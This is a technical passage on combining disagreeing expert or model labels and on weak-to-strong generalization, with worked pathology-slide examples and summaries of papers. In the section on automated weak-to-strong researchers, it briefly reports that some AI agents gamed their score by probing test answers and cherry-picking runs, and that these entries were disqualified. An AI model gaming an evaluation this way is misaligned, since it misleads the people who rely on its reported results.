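A full table needs a lot of data when there are many possible verdicts. On a five-point scale it has 25 cells per expert, and a few hundred cases leave most of them nearly empty. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, used five language models as judges of news summaries and compared their combined ratings with those of human experts. With 1,600 summaries, the Dawid-Skene ratings had a correlation of 0.555 with the human ones, compared with 0.521 for a plain average. With 50 summaries, the gap shrank to 0.529 against 0.526, while a statistical model with only five numbers per judge still reached 0.550. One of those numbers measures how sharply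 the judge tells good summaries from bad, and the other four describe how the judge uses the scale.

### One expert against two

The arithmetic is easier if each expert has a single competence, the chance of being right on any slide. Suppose three experts are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time, and half of all slides show atypia. On one slide the first expert says yes and the other two say no. The probability of these votes is

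- 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if yes is correct
- 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if no is correct

The first expert is therefore right with probability 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036) = 0.8. A developer could use 0.8 as the training target for yes, instead of the 0.33 given by the vote shares or the 0 given by the majority label.

The same calculation works for any number of independent experts if each vote has a weight of log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the expert's competence. The weights here are 2.20 for the first expert and 0.41 for each of the others, so it would take six of the weaker experts to outvote the first. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan et al., 2026) proves that no other way of combining the verdicts is more accurate when the experts err independently and the developer knows how often each is right. With these three experts, the weighted vote always follows the first and is right 90% of the time,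 while the majority is right 79% of the time.

Under this rule, even an expert who is right only 30% of the time is useful, because their weight is negative and their yes counts as evidence for no. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues, 2026) compares the conditions under which majority voting and the optimal weighted vote are right almost always as the crowd grows. The condition for majority voting requires enough competent members to make up for the poor ones, while the condition for the weighted vote only requires enough members whose accuracy is either above or below 50%. To use the weighted vote, though, a developer has to know which experts are above 50% and which are below.

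### Competence from agreement alone

It may seem impossible to learn these competences from votes without an answer key, but the experts' agreement with each other contains the information. Let a = 2p − 1, so that a is 1 for an expert who is always right, 0 for one who guesses and −1 for one who is always wrong. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, then

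(share of slides on which they agree) − (share on which they disagree) = a₁ × a₂

The first expert and either of the weaker two agree on 58% of slides, which gives a score of 0.58 − 0.42 = 0.16. The two weaker experts agree with each other on 52%, which gives 0.04. Multiplying the first expert's two scores and dividing by the third cancels the weaker experts' competences:

a₁² = (a₁a₂ × a₁a₃) / a₂a₃ = (0.16 × 0.16) / 0.04 = 0.64

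So a₁ is 0.8 and the first expert is right 90% of the time. The same steps give 0.2 for each of the others, who are right 60% of the time.

EM reaches these values gradually. If all three estimates start at 70%, one round puts the first expert at 70.5% and the others at 68.1%, and a second round puts them at 71.2% and 67.0%. The first expert's estimate rises because they are outvoted on 18% of slides, compared with 24% for each of the others. Later rounds widen the gap until the estimates reach 90% and 60%.

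This can work on real answers. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* applies a one-number version of the model to nine small language models and 1,560 questions. When each model gave a single answer, majority voting was right 63.0% of the time. Weights estimated from agreement raised this to 72.3%, and weights taken from known answers were only slightly better, at 73.0%. On questions where some model had the right answer but it was not the clear favourite, majority voting was right 6.2% of the time, while the weighted combination, using eight sampled answers per model, was right 55.5% of the time.

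Weighting votes by such estimates helps less when the voters are similar in skill. Ai and colleagues estimated the accuracy of four strong language models from how often they agreed. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the weighted vote scored 90.4%, above the majority vote's 89.3% but below the best single model's 91.0%.

### Experts who are all wrong, and experts who are nearly copies

Suppose the three experts were right 10%, 40% and 40% of the time instead of 90%, 60% and 60%. Every a would change sign, but each product of two would stay the same, so the experts would agree exactly as often as before. We therefore cannot tell from their votes on yes-or-no questions whether a panel is competent or usually wrong. The usual solution is to assume that most experts are better than chance, which is reasonable for pathologists in general but false on the misleading slides.

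The symmetry breaks with three or more possible answers, because two experts who are always right agree every time, while two who are always wrong will often choose different wrong answers. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* proves that, with at least three answers, everyone's competence can be determined from the votes if at least three experts do better or worse than random guessing, even if all of them do worse. The proof assumes that errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong answers. A misleading feature that draws most experts to the same wrong diagnosis violates both assumptions.

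The other failure comes from shared training. Suppose the two weaker experts are still right 60% of the time, but they learned from the same teacher and now agree on 90% of slides. Their score with each other rises from 0.04 to 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, while each one's score with the first expert stays at 0.16. The formula then gives the first expert an a of √(0.16 × 0.16 / 0.8) = 0.18 and each of the others √0.8 = 0.89.

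| | First expert | Each weaker expert |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 90% | 60% |
| Estimate if errors are independent | 90% | 60% |
| Estimate if the weaker two agree on 90% of slides | 59% | 95% |

When the first expert disagrees with the other two, the model assigns a 99.6% probability to the pair being right, but the first expert is right on 85% of such slides. Another model trained on these estimates would learn to assign near certainty to answers that are usually wrong.

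*Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (Berti-Equille, 2026) reports the same failure in a panel of 13 AI agents. Six ran on one weak language model and answered 43% to 49% of a sample of MMLU questions correctly, while four ran on a stronger model and answered 76% to 83% correctly. The Dawid-Skene method rated the weak group as the most reliable. Its answers matched that group's most common answer on 98.8% of questions, and it scored 50.0%, compared with 62.4% for a plain majority vote. The same program beat the majority vote on simulated agents with independent errors, so the dependence between the real agents' errors caused the failure.

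### Weighting in the 100-slide example

All five pathologists in the slide example are equally good, so their weights are equal and weighting gains nothing over the majority vote.

The agreement formula also overrates these experts. Any two of them agree on 72.4% of slides, which gives a score of 0.448 and an estimated accuracy of 83%, but their true accuracy is 78%. Most of the overestimate occurs because the formula counts the majority's shared mistakes on misleading slides as correct answers.

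Weighting can fail even when one panel member is better than the others. Suppose one of the five has learned to recognise the misleading feature and gets all ten of those slides right, but is no better than the rest on the other 90. This specialist is right on 85 slides, the best record on the panel, but disagrees with the others more often than they disagree with each other. The agreement scores put the specialist at 79% and everyone else at 83%, so the method gives the lowest weight to the only person who could correct the panel.

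Estimating a separate competence for each kind of slide would not fix this. On the misleading slides alone, the other four experts would look competent and the specialist unreliable.

### Discounting near-copies

One fix is to make similar experts share a vote. Berti-Equille gave each agent a weight of one divided by the number of agents that ran on the same model, so the six weak agents together counted as one. This raised accuracy on the MMLU sample to 71.6% without using any known answers. For pathologists, the equivalent might be to group people who trained at the same hospital.

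But discounting a group that agrees also discards its votes when it is right. Berti-Equille tested hundreds of smaller panels drawn at random from the 13 agents. On MMLU, discounting beat the majority vote in 98% of panels whose largest group was not the most accurate, but lost in 84% of panels whose largest group was the most accurate. Berti-Equille could not reliably tell these two kinds of panel apart using two statistics computed from the votes alone.

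Ahn proposes a warning sign that needs no answer key, which is that some judges agree with the rest of the panel much less than others do. Weighting helped more on such panels. This sign can identify panels where a few judges rate almost at random, but it can't distinguish a careless judge from the only judge who is right.

Another approach is to build shared errors into the statistical model. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* describes a version that adds a second hidden quantity for each question, a tempting wrong answer that may attract a group of models. The nine models did agree on wrong answers more often than independence predicts, yet this version was slightly less accurate than the simple one. The simple version was badly overconfident, with an average confidence of 99.1% in answers that were right 76.9% of the time. A developer would need to correct its probabilities before using them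 as training targets.

### A few known answers, or bounds

Known answers are far more useful than extra votes. In Berti-Equille's experiment, 20 labelled questions were enough to choose a single agent that scored about 80%, higher than any method of combining all 13 agents. Labels also let a developer determine whether a panel is mostly right or mostly wrong, which is impossible from the votes alone.

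Twenty labelled cases are usually enough to distinguish an expert who is right 90% of the time from one who is right 60% of the time, but distinguishing 80% from 75% would take roughly 500. The labelled cases also have to resemble the rest. In the slide example, only two of 20 randomly chosen slides would be misleading, and if the slides with known answers are mostly easy, none of them may be. Experts would then get high weights for their accuracy on easy slides and keep those weights on slides where most of them are wrong.

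A developer can also use known answers to choose how to combine votes. Hossain and colleagues found that the best rule depended on whether nearly all judges shared a mistake or only a subgroup did. They therefore trained a selector that uses a small set of trusted examples to pick a rule. On eight datasets of factual claims, with 100 labelled examples each, the selector chose plain majority voting every time, so it is more useful as a safeguard than for improving accuracy.

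If a developer can't justify any assumption about how experts' errors depend on each other, they can only give a range of estimates. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) proves that with unrestricted dependence, and given only the votes, the share of cases for which yes is correct could be anything from 0 to 1, because the votes might be unrelated to the truth.

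Outside evidence narrows the range. Suppose that a panel's majority says yes on 40% of slides. A separate study with known answers shows that such a majority says yes on at least 85% of slides with atypia, and no on at least 85% of slides without it. The true share of slides with atypia must then lie between

(0.40 + 0.85 − 1) / 0.85 = 29% and 0.40 / 0.85 = 47%

The range holds no matter how strongly the experts' errors depend on each other. But it describes the whole collection of slides, so it can't be used to judge any particular one.

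### The surprisingly popular answer

All these methods use only the experts' verdicts. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) also ask each person to predict how everyone else will vote. Their rule picks the answer that gets more votes than people predicted.

Their example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because Philadelphia is large and famous, and expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg say no and expect to be in the minority. Both groups therefore predict many yes votes. The actual share of yes votes is lower than the average prediction, so the rule picks no.

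The two kinds of slide with the same vote count could differ in the predictions. Suppose 70% of experts say yes to each of the slides below.

| Slide | Yes voters predict | No voters predict | Average prediction | Actual yes votes | Rule picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, yes is correct | 75% yes | 45% yes | 66% | 70% | Yes |
| Misleading, no is correct | 85% yes | 75% yes | 82% | 70% | No |

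These predictions are invented, and the result depends on whether the experts who voted no on the misleading slide know that its feature fools most of their colleagues. If they answered correctly by chance, their predictions would not reflect this knowledge, and the rule could fail.

Asking experts how confident they are can't replace estimating their competence. Prelec and colleagues prove that two questions can have the same votes and confidence levels but opposite correct answers, even if everyone reasons perfectly. Under the same idealised assumptions, their rule always picks the answer that best fits the group's evidence.

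The method was tested on 490 yes-or-no items, including state capitals, skin lesions that dermatologists judged benign or malignant, and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting overall, 48% fewer on state capitals, and 14% fewer on general knowledge. In each study, its answers also matched the truth more closely than those of the other methods, after correcting for chance agreement.

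The art prices show how a majority vote can lose information that individual voters have. Professionals know that few works sell for more than $30,000, so each leans towards a low price. The average professional recognised a $100,000 work as expensive 30% of the time, but the majority did so only 10% of the time. The new rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed to judge a work expensive from 50% to about 25%. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (Hosseini, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to ranking several options and found that even a little information about people's predictions was enough to beat standard voting methods.

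The rule has not worked for language models. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) asked five open models for answers and predictions on four sets of questions, and neither this rule nor any other they tried consistently beat majority voting. On a small set of yes-or-no questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level problems, the opposite of the rule's choice was right 80% of the time. On the other sets the opposite choice did no better than chance, so a developer couldn't simply reverse the rule. The models were better at predicting each other's answers than at finding the right one, and the researchers conclude that groups of models rarely contain a minority that both knows the answer and expects the majority to miss it.

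Ai and colleagues reach a similar result after inferring the predictions from how often the models' answers coincided, instead of asking the models for them. They prove that when voters make independent errors and are no worse than chance, this version of the rule gives the correct answer a smaller lead on average than majority voting does. In a simulation with four voters who were right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time, the rule answered 79.9% of two-option questions correctly, compared with 85.1% for majority voting. The simulated voters shared no misconception that the rule could correct, so it could only lower accuracy.

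## Weak-to-strong generalization: a student that beats its supervisor

Developers weight votes to try to repair the labels before training. They can also leave the labels as they are and hope that a capable model won't learn every mistake in them, which often works to some extent. When a more capable model, the strong student, becomes more accurate than the weak supervisor whose labels it learned from, researchers call it weak-to-strong generalization.

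### The experiment and its measure

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced the standard test at OpenAI. They wanted to know how people could supervise models more capable than themselves, and they used a small model to stand in for the people. For each task they trained three models:

1. The weak supervisor is a small model that they fine-tuned on correct answers for half of the data. It then labelled the other half.
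2. The strong student is a larger pretrained model that they fine-tuned on the supervisor's labels, mistakes included.
3. The ceiling is another copy of the larger model, which they fine-tuned on correct answers. Its accuracy is an estimate of the best the student could do.

Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR), the part of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling that the student closes:

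PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 70% of the time, the student 80% and the ceiling 90%, the PGR is (80 − 70) / (90 − 70) = 0.5. A student that matches its supervisor scores 0, one that reaches the ceiling scores 1, and one that does worse than its supervisor scores below 0.

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, some of which had ten million times as much pretraining compute as others.

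| Task | What the model had to judge | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | Yes-or-no questions on topics such as science, ethics and the tone of a text | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | The best next move | Near 0 with the weakest supervisors, above 0.4 when supervisor and student were close in size |
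| Reward modelling | Which of two chatbot replies people preferred | Usually about 0.1, almost never above 0.2 |

Students nearly always beat their supervisors, but on the chess puzzles the share of the performance gap recovered (PGR) fell as the student got larger. Using two intermediate models, each labelling data for the next larger one, helped a lot with chess, a little with language tasks and not at all with reward modelling.

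Reward modelling is the task most like learning a panel's opinions, and even its "correct" answers are people's preferences. Burns and colleagues left open why weak-to-strong generalization worked so much worse on it than on the language tasks. Fine-tuning the student first on the conversations, without the preferences, raised the performance gap recovered (PGR) by 0.1 to 0.2.

A high PGR doesn't prove that the labels taught the student much, because PGR is measured from the supervisor's accuracy, not the student's accuracy before fine-tuning. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) give an example in *Trust Functions*. On general-knowledge questions, a supervisor with 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) was right 43.1% of the time. A student with 13 billion was right 73.8% of the time without fine-tuning, 74.7% after training on the supervisor's labels and 81.2% after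 training on correct answers. The PGR is 0.83, but the student would have scored 0.81 without fine-tuning. The supervisor's labels closed only 12% of the gap between the student's original accuracy and its accuracy after training on correct answers. In the chess experiment, some students with much weaker supervisors did worse than the same model without fine-tuning.

Weak labels can still be useful. In another model family, training on labels from a supervisor that was right 52.6% of the time raised a student's accuracy from 79.4% to 86.0%, close to the 87.0% reached by training on correct answers.

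### Why the student doesn't copy every mistake

A supervisor so much worse than its student can't be teaching it many new facts. Burns and colleagues argue that a large pretrained model already represents the task, and that the labels mainly show it which of the many things it has learned to report. A pathology model that learned to recognise atypia in pretraining may need only a rough indication that the developer is asking about atypia.

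Burns and colleagues tested whether the student succeeds only because it saw the answers in pretraining. They used image models that had learned from pictures without labels, and had an old image classifier, right 56.6% of the time, label pictures for them. The best student reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, a PGR of 0.42, so a student can beat its supervisor without having seen the answers.

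Some of the supervisor's mistakes are also hard for the student to learn. In the main experiments, students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have copied some errors. But larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, even though their training rewarded copying and they had more capacity to copy them.

Burns and colleagues then varied the kind of mistake while keeping the supervisor's accuracy fixed. When the wrong labels were random, the student did much better than its labels, because the mistakes had no pattern to learn. When the supervisor used only a subset of the student's own internal features, the student could reproduce its mistakes exactly and gained almost nothing. In the most extreme version, they added a sentence to every question giving the supervisor's opinion, and the average PGR on the language tasks fell from about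 0.2 to 0.002.

In the slide example, slips on hard slides are difficult for a student to fit, but a capable student can learn the errors caused by the misleading feature because they follow a pattern. Human mistakes may also be easier to imitate than a small model's, because models pretrain on so much human writing.

### The confidence loss

To discourage copying, Burns and colleagues added a term to the training objective that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers. This is called the confidence loss. It amounts to replacing the supervisor's label with a mixture:

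target = (1 − α) × supervisor's label + α × student's own answer, rounded to 0 or 1

For the largest students, the weight α rises from 0 to 0.75 over the first fifth of training and stays there. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8, but it did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning for smaller students. It also cut the share of the supervisor's mistakes that students copied.

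Suppose 30% of experts give the correct answer on a misleading slide and the student gives that answer a probability of 0.9. Ordinary training on soft labels sets the target for that answer at 0.3. The confidence loss at full strength raises the target to 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the student keeps its correct answer.

The confidence loss also reinforces the student's answer when the student is wrong. On a hard slide where 70% of experts are right but the student gives the correct answer a probability of only 0.4, the target for that answer becomes 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.175, so training makes the mistake worse. On the misleading slide, the target for the correct answer stays below one half until α passes 0.29, which takes about 8% of the training. A student that learned the experts' verdict that quickly would switch to the wrong answer, and the confidence loss would then lock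 it in.

The rounding also requires outside information about how often the correct answer is yes. Burns and colleagues set the cut-off so that half of the cases in each batch counted as yes, because half of the correct answers in their data were yes. With biopsy slides, the developer would have to know what share show atypia, and an estimate from the panel's votes could contain the panel's shared errors.

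### How much disagreement is worth

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a simple relation between the student's gain and its misfit, which is how far the trained student still disagrees with the labels it was trained on:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

Each quantity is an average squared difference. The student's error is its distance from the truth, the supervisor's error is the labels' distance from the truth, and the misfit is the distance between the student and the labels. The theorem assumes that

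- training finds the best possible fit to the labels among all the answer patterns the student can produce,
- any blend of two such patterns is also one the student can produce (the patterns form a convex set), which holds when fine-tuning adjusts only the last linear layer of a network that outputs a number, and
- the truth is one of those patterns.

The proof is geometric, with each pattern of answers represented as a point. The student's possible patterns form a region that contains the truth, while the supervisor's labels usually lie outside it. Training moves the student to the point in the region nearest to the labels. From there, the directions to the labels and to the truth must be at least 90 degrees apart, because otherwise a small step towards the truth would bring the student closer to the labels. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from the labels to the truth is then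 at least the sum of the squared distances from the student to the labels and from the student to the truth.

In the slide example, we score each slide by the probability given to the correct answer, so the true score is always 1. The experts' vote shares for the correct answer are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3 on the three kinds of slide, and their average squared error is (60 × 0.1² + 30 × 0.3² + 10 × 0.7²) / 100 = 0.082. The table shows three students that each fit these shares as closely as they can.

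| Student | Misfit | Error against the truth | Slides right out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every slide correctly but can't tell which ones fool the experts | 0.034 | 0.048 | 100 |
| Also recognises the feature that fools them | 0 | 0.082 | 90 |
| Can't read the slides at all and always answers 50% | 0.112 | 0.25 | 50 |

For the student that can't tell which slides fool the experts, misfit and error add up to exactly 0.082. The student that recognises the misleading feature fits the votes perfectly, so it is no more accurate than they are. The student that can't read the slides has the largest misfit and the worst answers. Its result doesn't contradict the theorem, because the truth is not among the patterns it can produce.

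The cap argument assumes that training makes the model reproduce the experts' verdict distribution, so that the misfit is zero. Weak-to-strong results show that this assumption fails if the student can already represent the truth and the truth is easier for it to fit than the supervisor's mistakes. A developer can measure the misfit without an answer key, but can't use it to tell whether those two conditions hold.

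Charikar and colleagues also showed that the result holds, with small extra error terms, when the student can only approximate the truth and sees a limited number of labels. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumptions about convexity and the truth. Its inequality has an extra term that vanishes when the student's answers match the average of all the supervisors that could have produced that student. Such a student has averaged out the quirks of its particular supervisor, but it keeps any mistake that all those supervisors would make. The analysis also implies that more confident predictions help the student beat its supervisor, which fits the success of the confidence loss.

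### Stopping before the student catches up

Ordinary fine-tuning does not guarantee that the misfit stays above zero. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data the student should imitate its supervisor perfectly and the PGR should be zero. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) makes the same point about newer methods that train a student to match a weaker model's word-by-word probabilities. At best, these methods reproduce the weak model or something derived from it. The paper instead proposes using the changes in the weak model during its own training only to rescale the student's updates, so that the weak model's answers never become the target.

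With ordinary fine-tuning, the student's advantage depends on not fully fitting the supervisor's labels. When Burns and colleagues tracked students with much weaker supervisors, accuracy often rose at first and then fell before the student had seen all the data once. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR by 0.15 over training to the end, but they needed the correct answers to find that moment. Stopping when the student best matched the supervisor's labels on held-out cases recovered only about a third of that gain.

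Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, show how the early gain can arise. They analysed simulated images in which an easy signal, a hard signal or both indicated the right label. The weak supervisor could learn only the easy signals and guessed on images that had only hard ones. The student learned the hard signals from images with both, which the supervisor labelled correctly because of the easy signal. With plenty of data, the student reached almost zero error on new images while it still disagreed with many of its training labels. When they kept training the student until it fitted every label, its error rose back to about the supervisor's level.

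A model could learn the faint signs on hard slides in the same way, from slides where they appear next to obvious signs. The simulation gives less reason for optimism about the misleading slides, because its supervisor guessed at random on the images it couldn't read, whereas the experts lean towards the wrong answer.

A student can even beat a supervisor that is no less capable. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied a supervisor and a student that are both linear formulas with the same number of weights and the same training rule. The supervisor learns from noisy data and then labels new cases for the student. If there are at least as many new cases as weights, the student copies the supervisor exactly. With fewer cases, it can recover only part of the supervisor's formula, mostly the directions in which the cases vary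 most. If the useful signal is concentrated in those directions, the student loses more noise than signal and ends up more accurate, although with too few cases it can lose too much of the signal. If the cases vary equally in all directions, the student loses signal and noise in proportion and gains nothing.

Zeinalpour and Najafi cite a large study of language models by Busbridge and colleagues that found a similar pattern, in which extra labels from the supervisor eventually eliminated the student's advantage. For a panel, this means that collecting more verdicts has a drawback as well as a benefit, because the student gets more chances to learn what fools the experts. The supervisor's errors in the linear model come from random noise, so the result doesn't show that a small training set would remove a shared misconception.

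### When the supervisor relies on the wrong feature

The misleading feature on the slides is a spurious correlation, a feature that often goes together with the answer but doesn't determine it. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied supervisors that had learned such features. In one of their four image collections, the task is to identify types of bird, and the background matches the type in 95% of the training images.

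The theory predicts that the student beats its supervisor, given enough labels, when unusual images are equally common in the supervisor's training data and in the images it labels for the student. The gain shrinks as the two shares diverge, and can disappear even with unlimited labels. In the experiments too, a student whose supervisor had learned from unbalanced data gained most when its own images were similarly unbalanced, and less as they became more balanced. This is the reverse of the usual advice to balance a dataset. The likely reason is that a biased supervisor makes most of its mistakes on the unusual images, so a balanced set contains more wrong labels. Similarly, a developer who collected extra misleading slides for the panel to judge would mostly be adding wrong labels.

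Liu and colleagues improved the results by retraining the student only on the images it was most confident about, with a loss that penalizes confident disagreement less. This helped in 67 of 70 comparisons, with average relative gains of 4% to 12% depending on the image collection.

Students may also pick up a supervisor's weaknesses outside the task they are trained on. In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a student learned mathematics from a smaller expert model. The student's score on graduate-level science questions rose from 38.9 to 54.4, above the expert's 51.8. Its score on an instruction-following test fell from 26.3 to 25.9, close to the expert's 26.0, though a drop that small could be chance.

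Another remedy is to throw out labels that are probably wrong. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained a small network to predict, from the supervisor's internal activations, whether each label was correct. They kept only the labels that the network rated most likely to be correct. In the case where ordinary labels had barely helped, the student's accuracy rose to 80.9%, almost the same as with correct answers. The network needed correct answers from a related set of questions, and it worked less well when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles. A panel of pathologists has no activations to read, so a developer would have to predict its mistakes from the slides and the votes.

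### Automated researchers and the gap they closed

In 2026 Anthropic tested whether AI agents could find better methods on their own. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a supervisor with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. The models had to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred, a kind of task on which Burns and colleagues had recovered little of the performance gap. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working in parallel for five days at a cost of about $18,000, reached 0.97.

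Several of their methods combined the supervisor's labels with the student's existing knowledge. One, which reached 0.78, resembles the Dawid-Skene model, but it estimates the supervisor's reliability separately for each kind of case and adds the untrained student's predictions. Those predictions outweigh the supervisor's labels where the supervisor seems unreliable.

The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and receive a score computed from the correct answers. A developer with only a divided panel has no such score to guide the search. Some agents also exploited the scoring by picking lucky training runs and by changing one prediction at a time to work out individual test answers from the score. On coding problems, some ran the code to see whether it worked, which made the supervisor unnecessary. Anthropic disqualified such entries, but unlimited submissions still somewhat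 inflate the 0.97 figure.

A better test is whether the methods work on new tasks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on judging mathematics answers and 0.47 on judging code, about twice the result of the best human-tuned method. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code, where the student's own untrained judgments were much weaker.

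Wen and colleagues then tried the Dawid-Skene-like method on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, with data on which replies people found helpful. It improved accuracy by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. They think the model's initial preferences on these replies were too weak to correct the labels. They had only asked it to choose between A and B in a single word, and they suspect that letting it reason first would have drawn out more of its knowledge.

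## Weak-to-strong training with several supervisors who disagree

A student trained by one weak supervisor can outperform that supervisor if it doesn't copy all of its mistakes. With a divided panel, the developer also has to decide which experts the student should learn from and how much weight to give each. The most accurate experts are not always the best teachers, so favouring them may not produce the best student.

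### Which mistakes reach the student

Li and Cai (2026) prove this in *Accuracy Is Not Value* for a simple kind of student. As in the theorem on misfit, this student learns the answer pattern closest to its labels among those it can produce. It therefore reproduces the part of each supervisor's error that it can represent and drops the rest, so only the reproduced part affects how well the supervisor teaches.

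Suppose two experts read the slides in the example. Expert A misreads a random 22% of each kind of slide. Expert B reads every easy and hard slide correctly but misreads every slide with the misleading feature. A is right on 78 of the 100 slides and B on 90. The table shows the average squared errors of both experts and of two students that train on many slides. Both students can read the slides, but only one can recognise the feature that misleads B.

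| Source of labels | Expert's own error | Student that can't recognise the feature | Student that can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.22 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| Expert B | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

A's mistakes have no pattern, so both students average them out and get all 100 slides right. B's ten mistakes are all on slides that share a feature. The student that recognises this feature learns all ten mistakes, so it learns better from A, even though A is less accurate. The other student can't tell those ten slides from the rest, so B's mistakes only make it slightly less confident on every slide, and it learns better from B.

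Li and Cai give an example with two worlds. In both, the supervisors' average squared error is 5, made up of a component of 4 and a component of 1, and the student would have an error of 2 even if it trained on correct answers. In the first world the student can represent only the smaller component, so its error is 2 + 1 = 3. In the second it can represent only the larger one, so its error is 2 + 4 = 6, which is worse than the supervisors'. A developer could not tell the two worlds apart from the supervisors' accuracy, even knowing it exactly.

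The same problem can affect a weighted average. If one supervisor makes large errors that the student would drop and very few that it would keep, the student should rely on that supervisor, but weights based on the supervisors' own errors nearly ignore it. Li and Cai prove that the avoidable part of the student's error can then be arbitrarily many times larger than under the best weights.

### What disagreement leaves out

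Disagreement between supervisors shows how their judgments differ, but not the errors they share. Suppose two experts put the chance of atypia on a slide at 0.7 and 0.5. If the slide shows atypia, their errors are 0.3 and 0.5, so the first expert is closer. If it doesn't, their errors are 0.7 and 0.5, so the second is closer. Their estimates differ by 0.2 in both cases. More experts and more slides would measure such differences more precisely but would not reveal the shared part of the error, which helps determine who deserves more weight.

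Li and Cai construct a case with two supervisors and two possible worlds. A developer without correct answers would observe the same things in both worlds, including the same trained students. Training on the first supervisor's labels gives a student whose error is 1 higher than the supervisor's in one world and 3 lower in the other. The best weights on the two supervisors are 5/8 and 3/8 in one world and the reverse in the other. Any method that uses no correct answers must be wrong at least half the time, in at least one of these worlds, about whether training on the first supervisor's labels helps.

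A developer can get most of the information needed to weight the supervisors from a few questions with known answers. With k supervisors, the developer has to estimate at most k − 1 numbers, however large the student is. The expected extra error, compared with the best possible weights, is inversely proportional to the number of known answers. For five experts and yes-or-no questions, Li and Cai's bound on this error is 1/n with n known answers, or 0.01 with 100.

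This could matter a lot for the panel whose one specialist reads all ten misleading slides correctly. With equal weights, the correct answer gets 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 44% of the vote on a misleading slide, so a student that recognises the feature learns the wrong answer. Weighting members by their overall accuracy, 85% for the specialist and 78% for the others, raises the specialist's weight to 26% and the correct answer's share to 48%, which is still less than half. Once the specialist has more than 29% of the weight, the student's top answer is right on all 100 slides. Compared with training on the specialist alone, equal weighting adds 0.031 to the student's squared error, about three times the bound for 100 known answers.

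If no member of the panel can read the misleading slides, checking the verdicts against known answers can reveal the problem, but reweighting the members can't fix it. Every weighted average of their verdicts still assigns only about 30% to the correct answer.

The theory covers only squared error and students whose output is a linear function of their labels, and all the experiments are simulations. In one simulation, the rank correlation between supervisors' accuracy and their value to the student was 0.70 when their errors had no particular structure and 0.34 when the errors were structured. Li and Cai leave open how far accuracy and value to the student diverge in practice.

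### Experiments with several weak models

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation*, used a panel of small language models to imitate the variety of human opinion. Five models, with 0.8 to 1.4 billion parameters, each learned from 5,000 examples to judge whether an answer to a science exam question was right, and then labelled 5,000 more. They were 68.5% to 73.1% accurate. The student model, with about 7 billion parameters, reached 89.8% when trained on correct labels.

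The simplest way to combine the supervisors is to average the student's penalty over all their labels. Cui and colleagues' Bayesian method treats the labels as a small sample from a wider range of opinion. The student learns to output an amount of evidence for each answer, so its output can distinguish strong evidence on both sides from very little evidence. The table gives results with the confidence loss, which mixes the student's own answers into its training target.

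| Labels from | Accuracy | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Best single supervisor of the first three | 84.1% | 0.71 |
| Three supervisors, plain average | 83.1% | 0.66 |
| Three supervisors, Bayesian | 85.0% | 0.76 |
| Five supervisors, plain average | 85.3% | 0.75 |
| Five supervisors, Bayesian | 86.6% | 0.83 |

Averaging three supervisors was slightly worse than using the best one, though a developer without correct answers wouldn't know which one was best. A method that estimates the supervisors' accuracy from their agreement, much like the Dawid-Skene model, did no better than the plain average with three supervisors (82.5%) and about the same with five (85.5%). Without the confidence loss, no method of combining five supervisors beat the best single one, which gave 83.2%. So most of the benefit seems to come from combining several opinions with the student model's existing knowledge.

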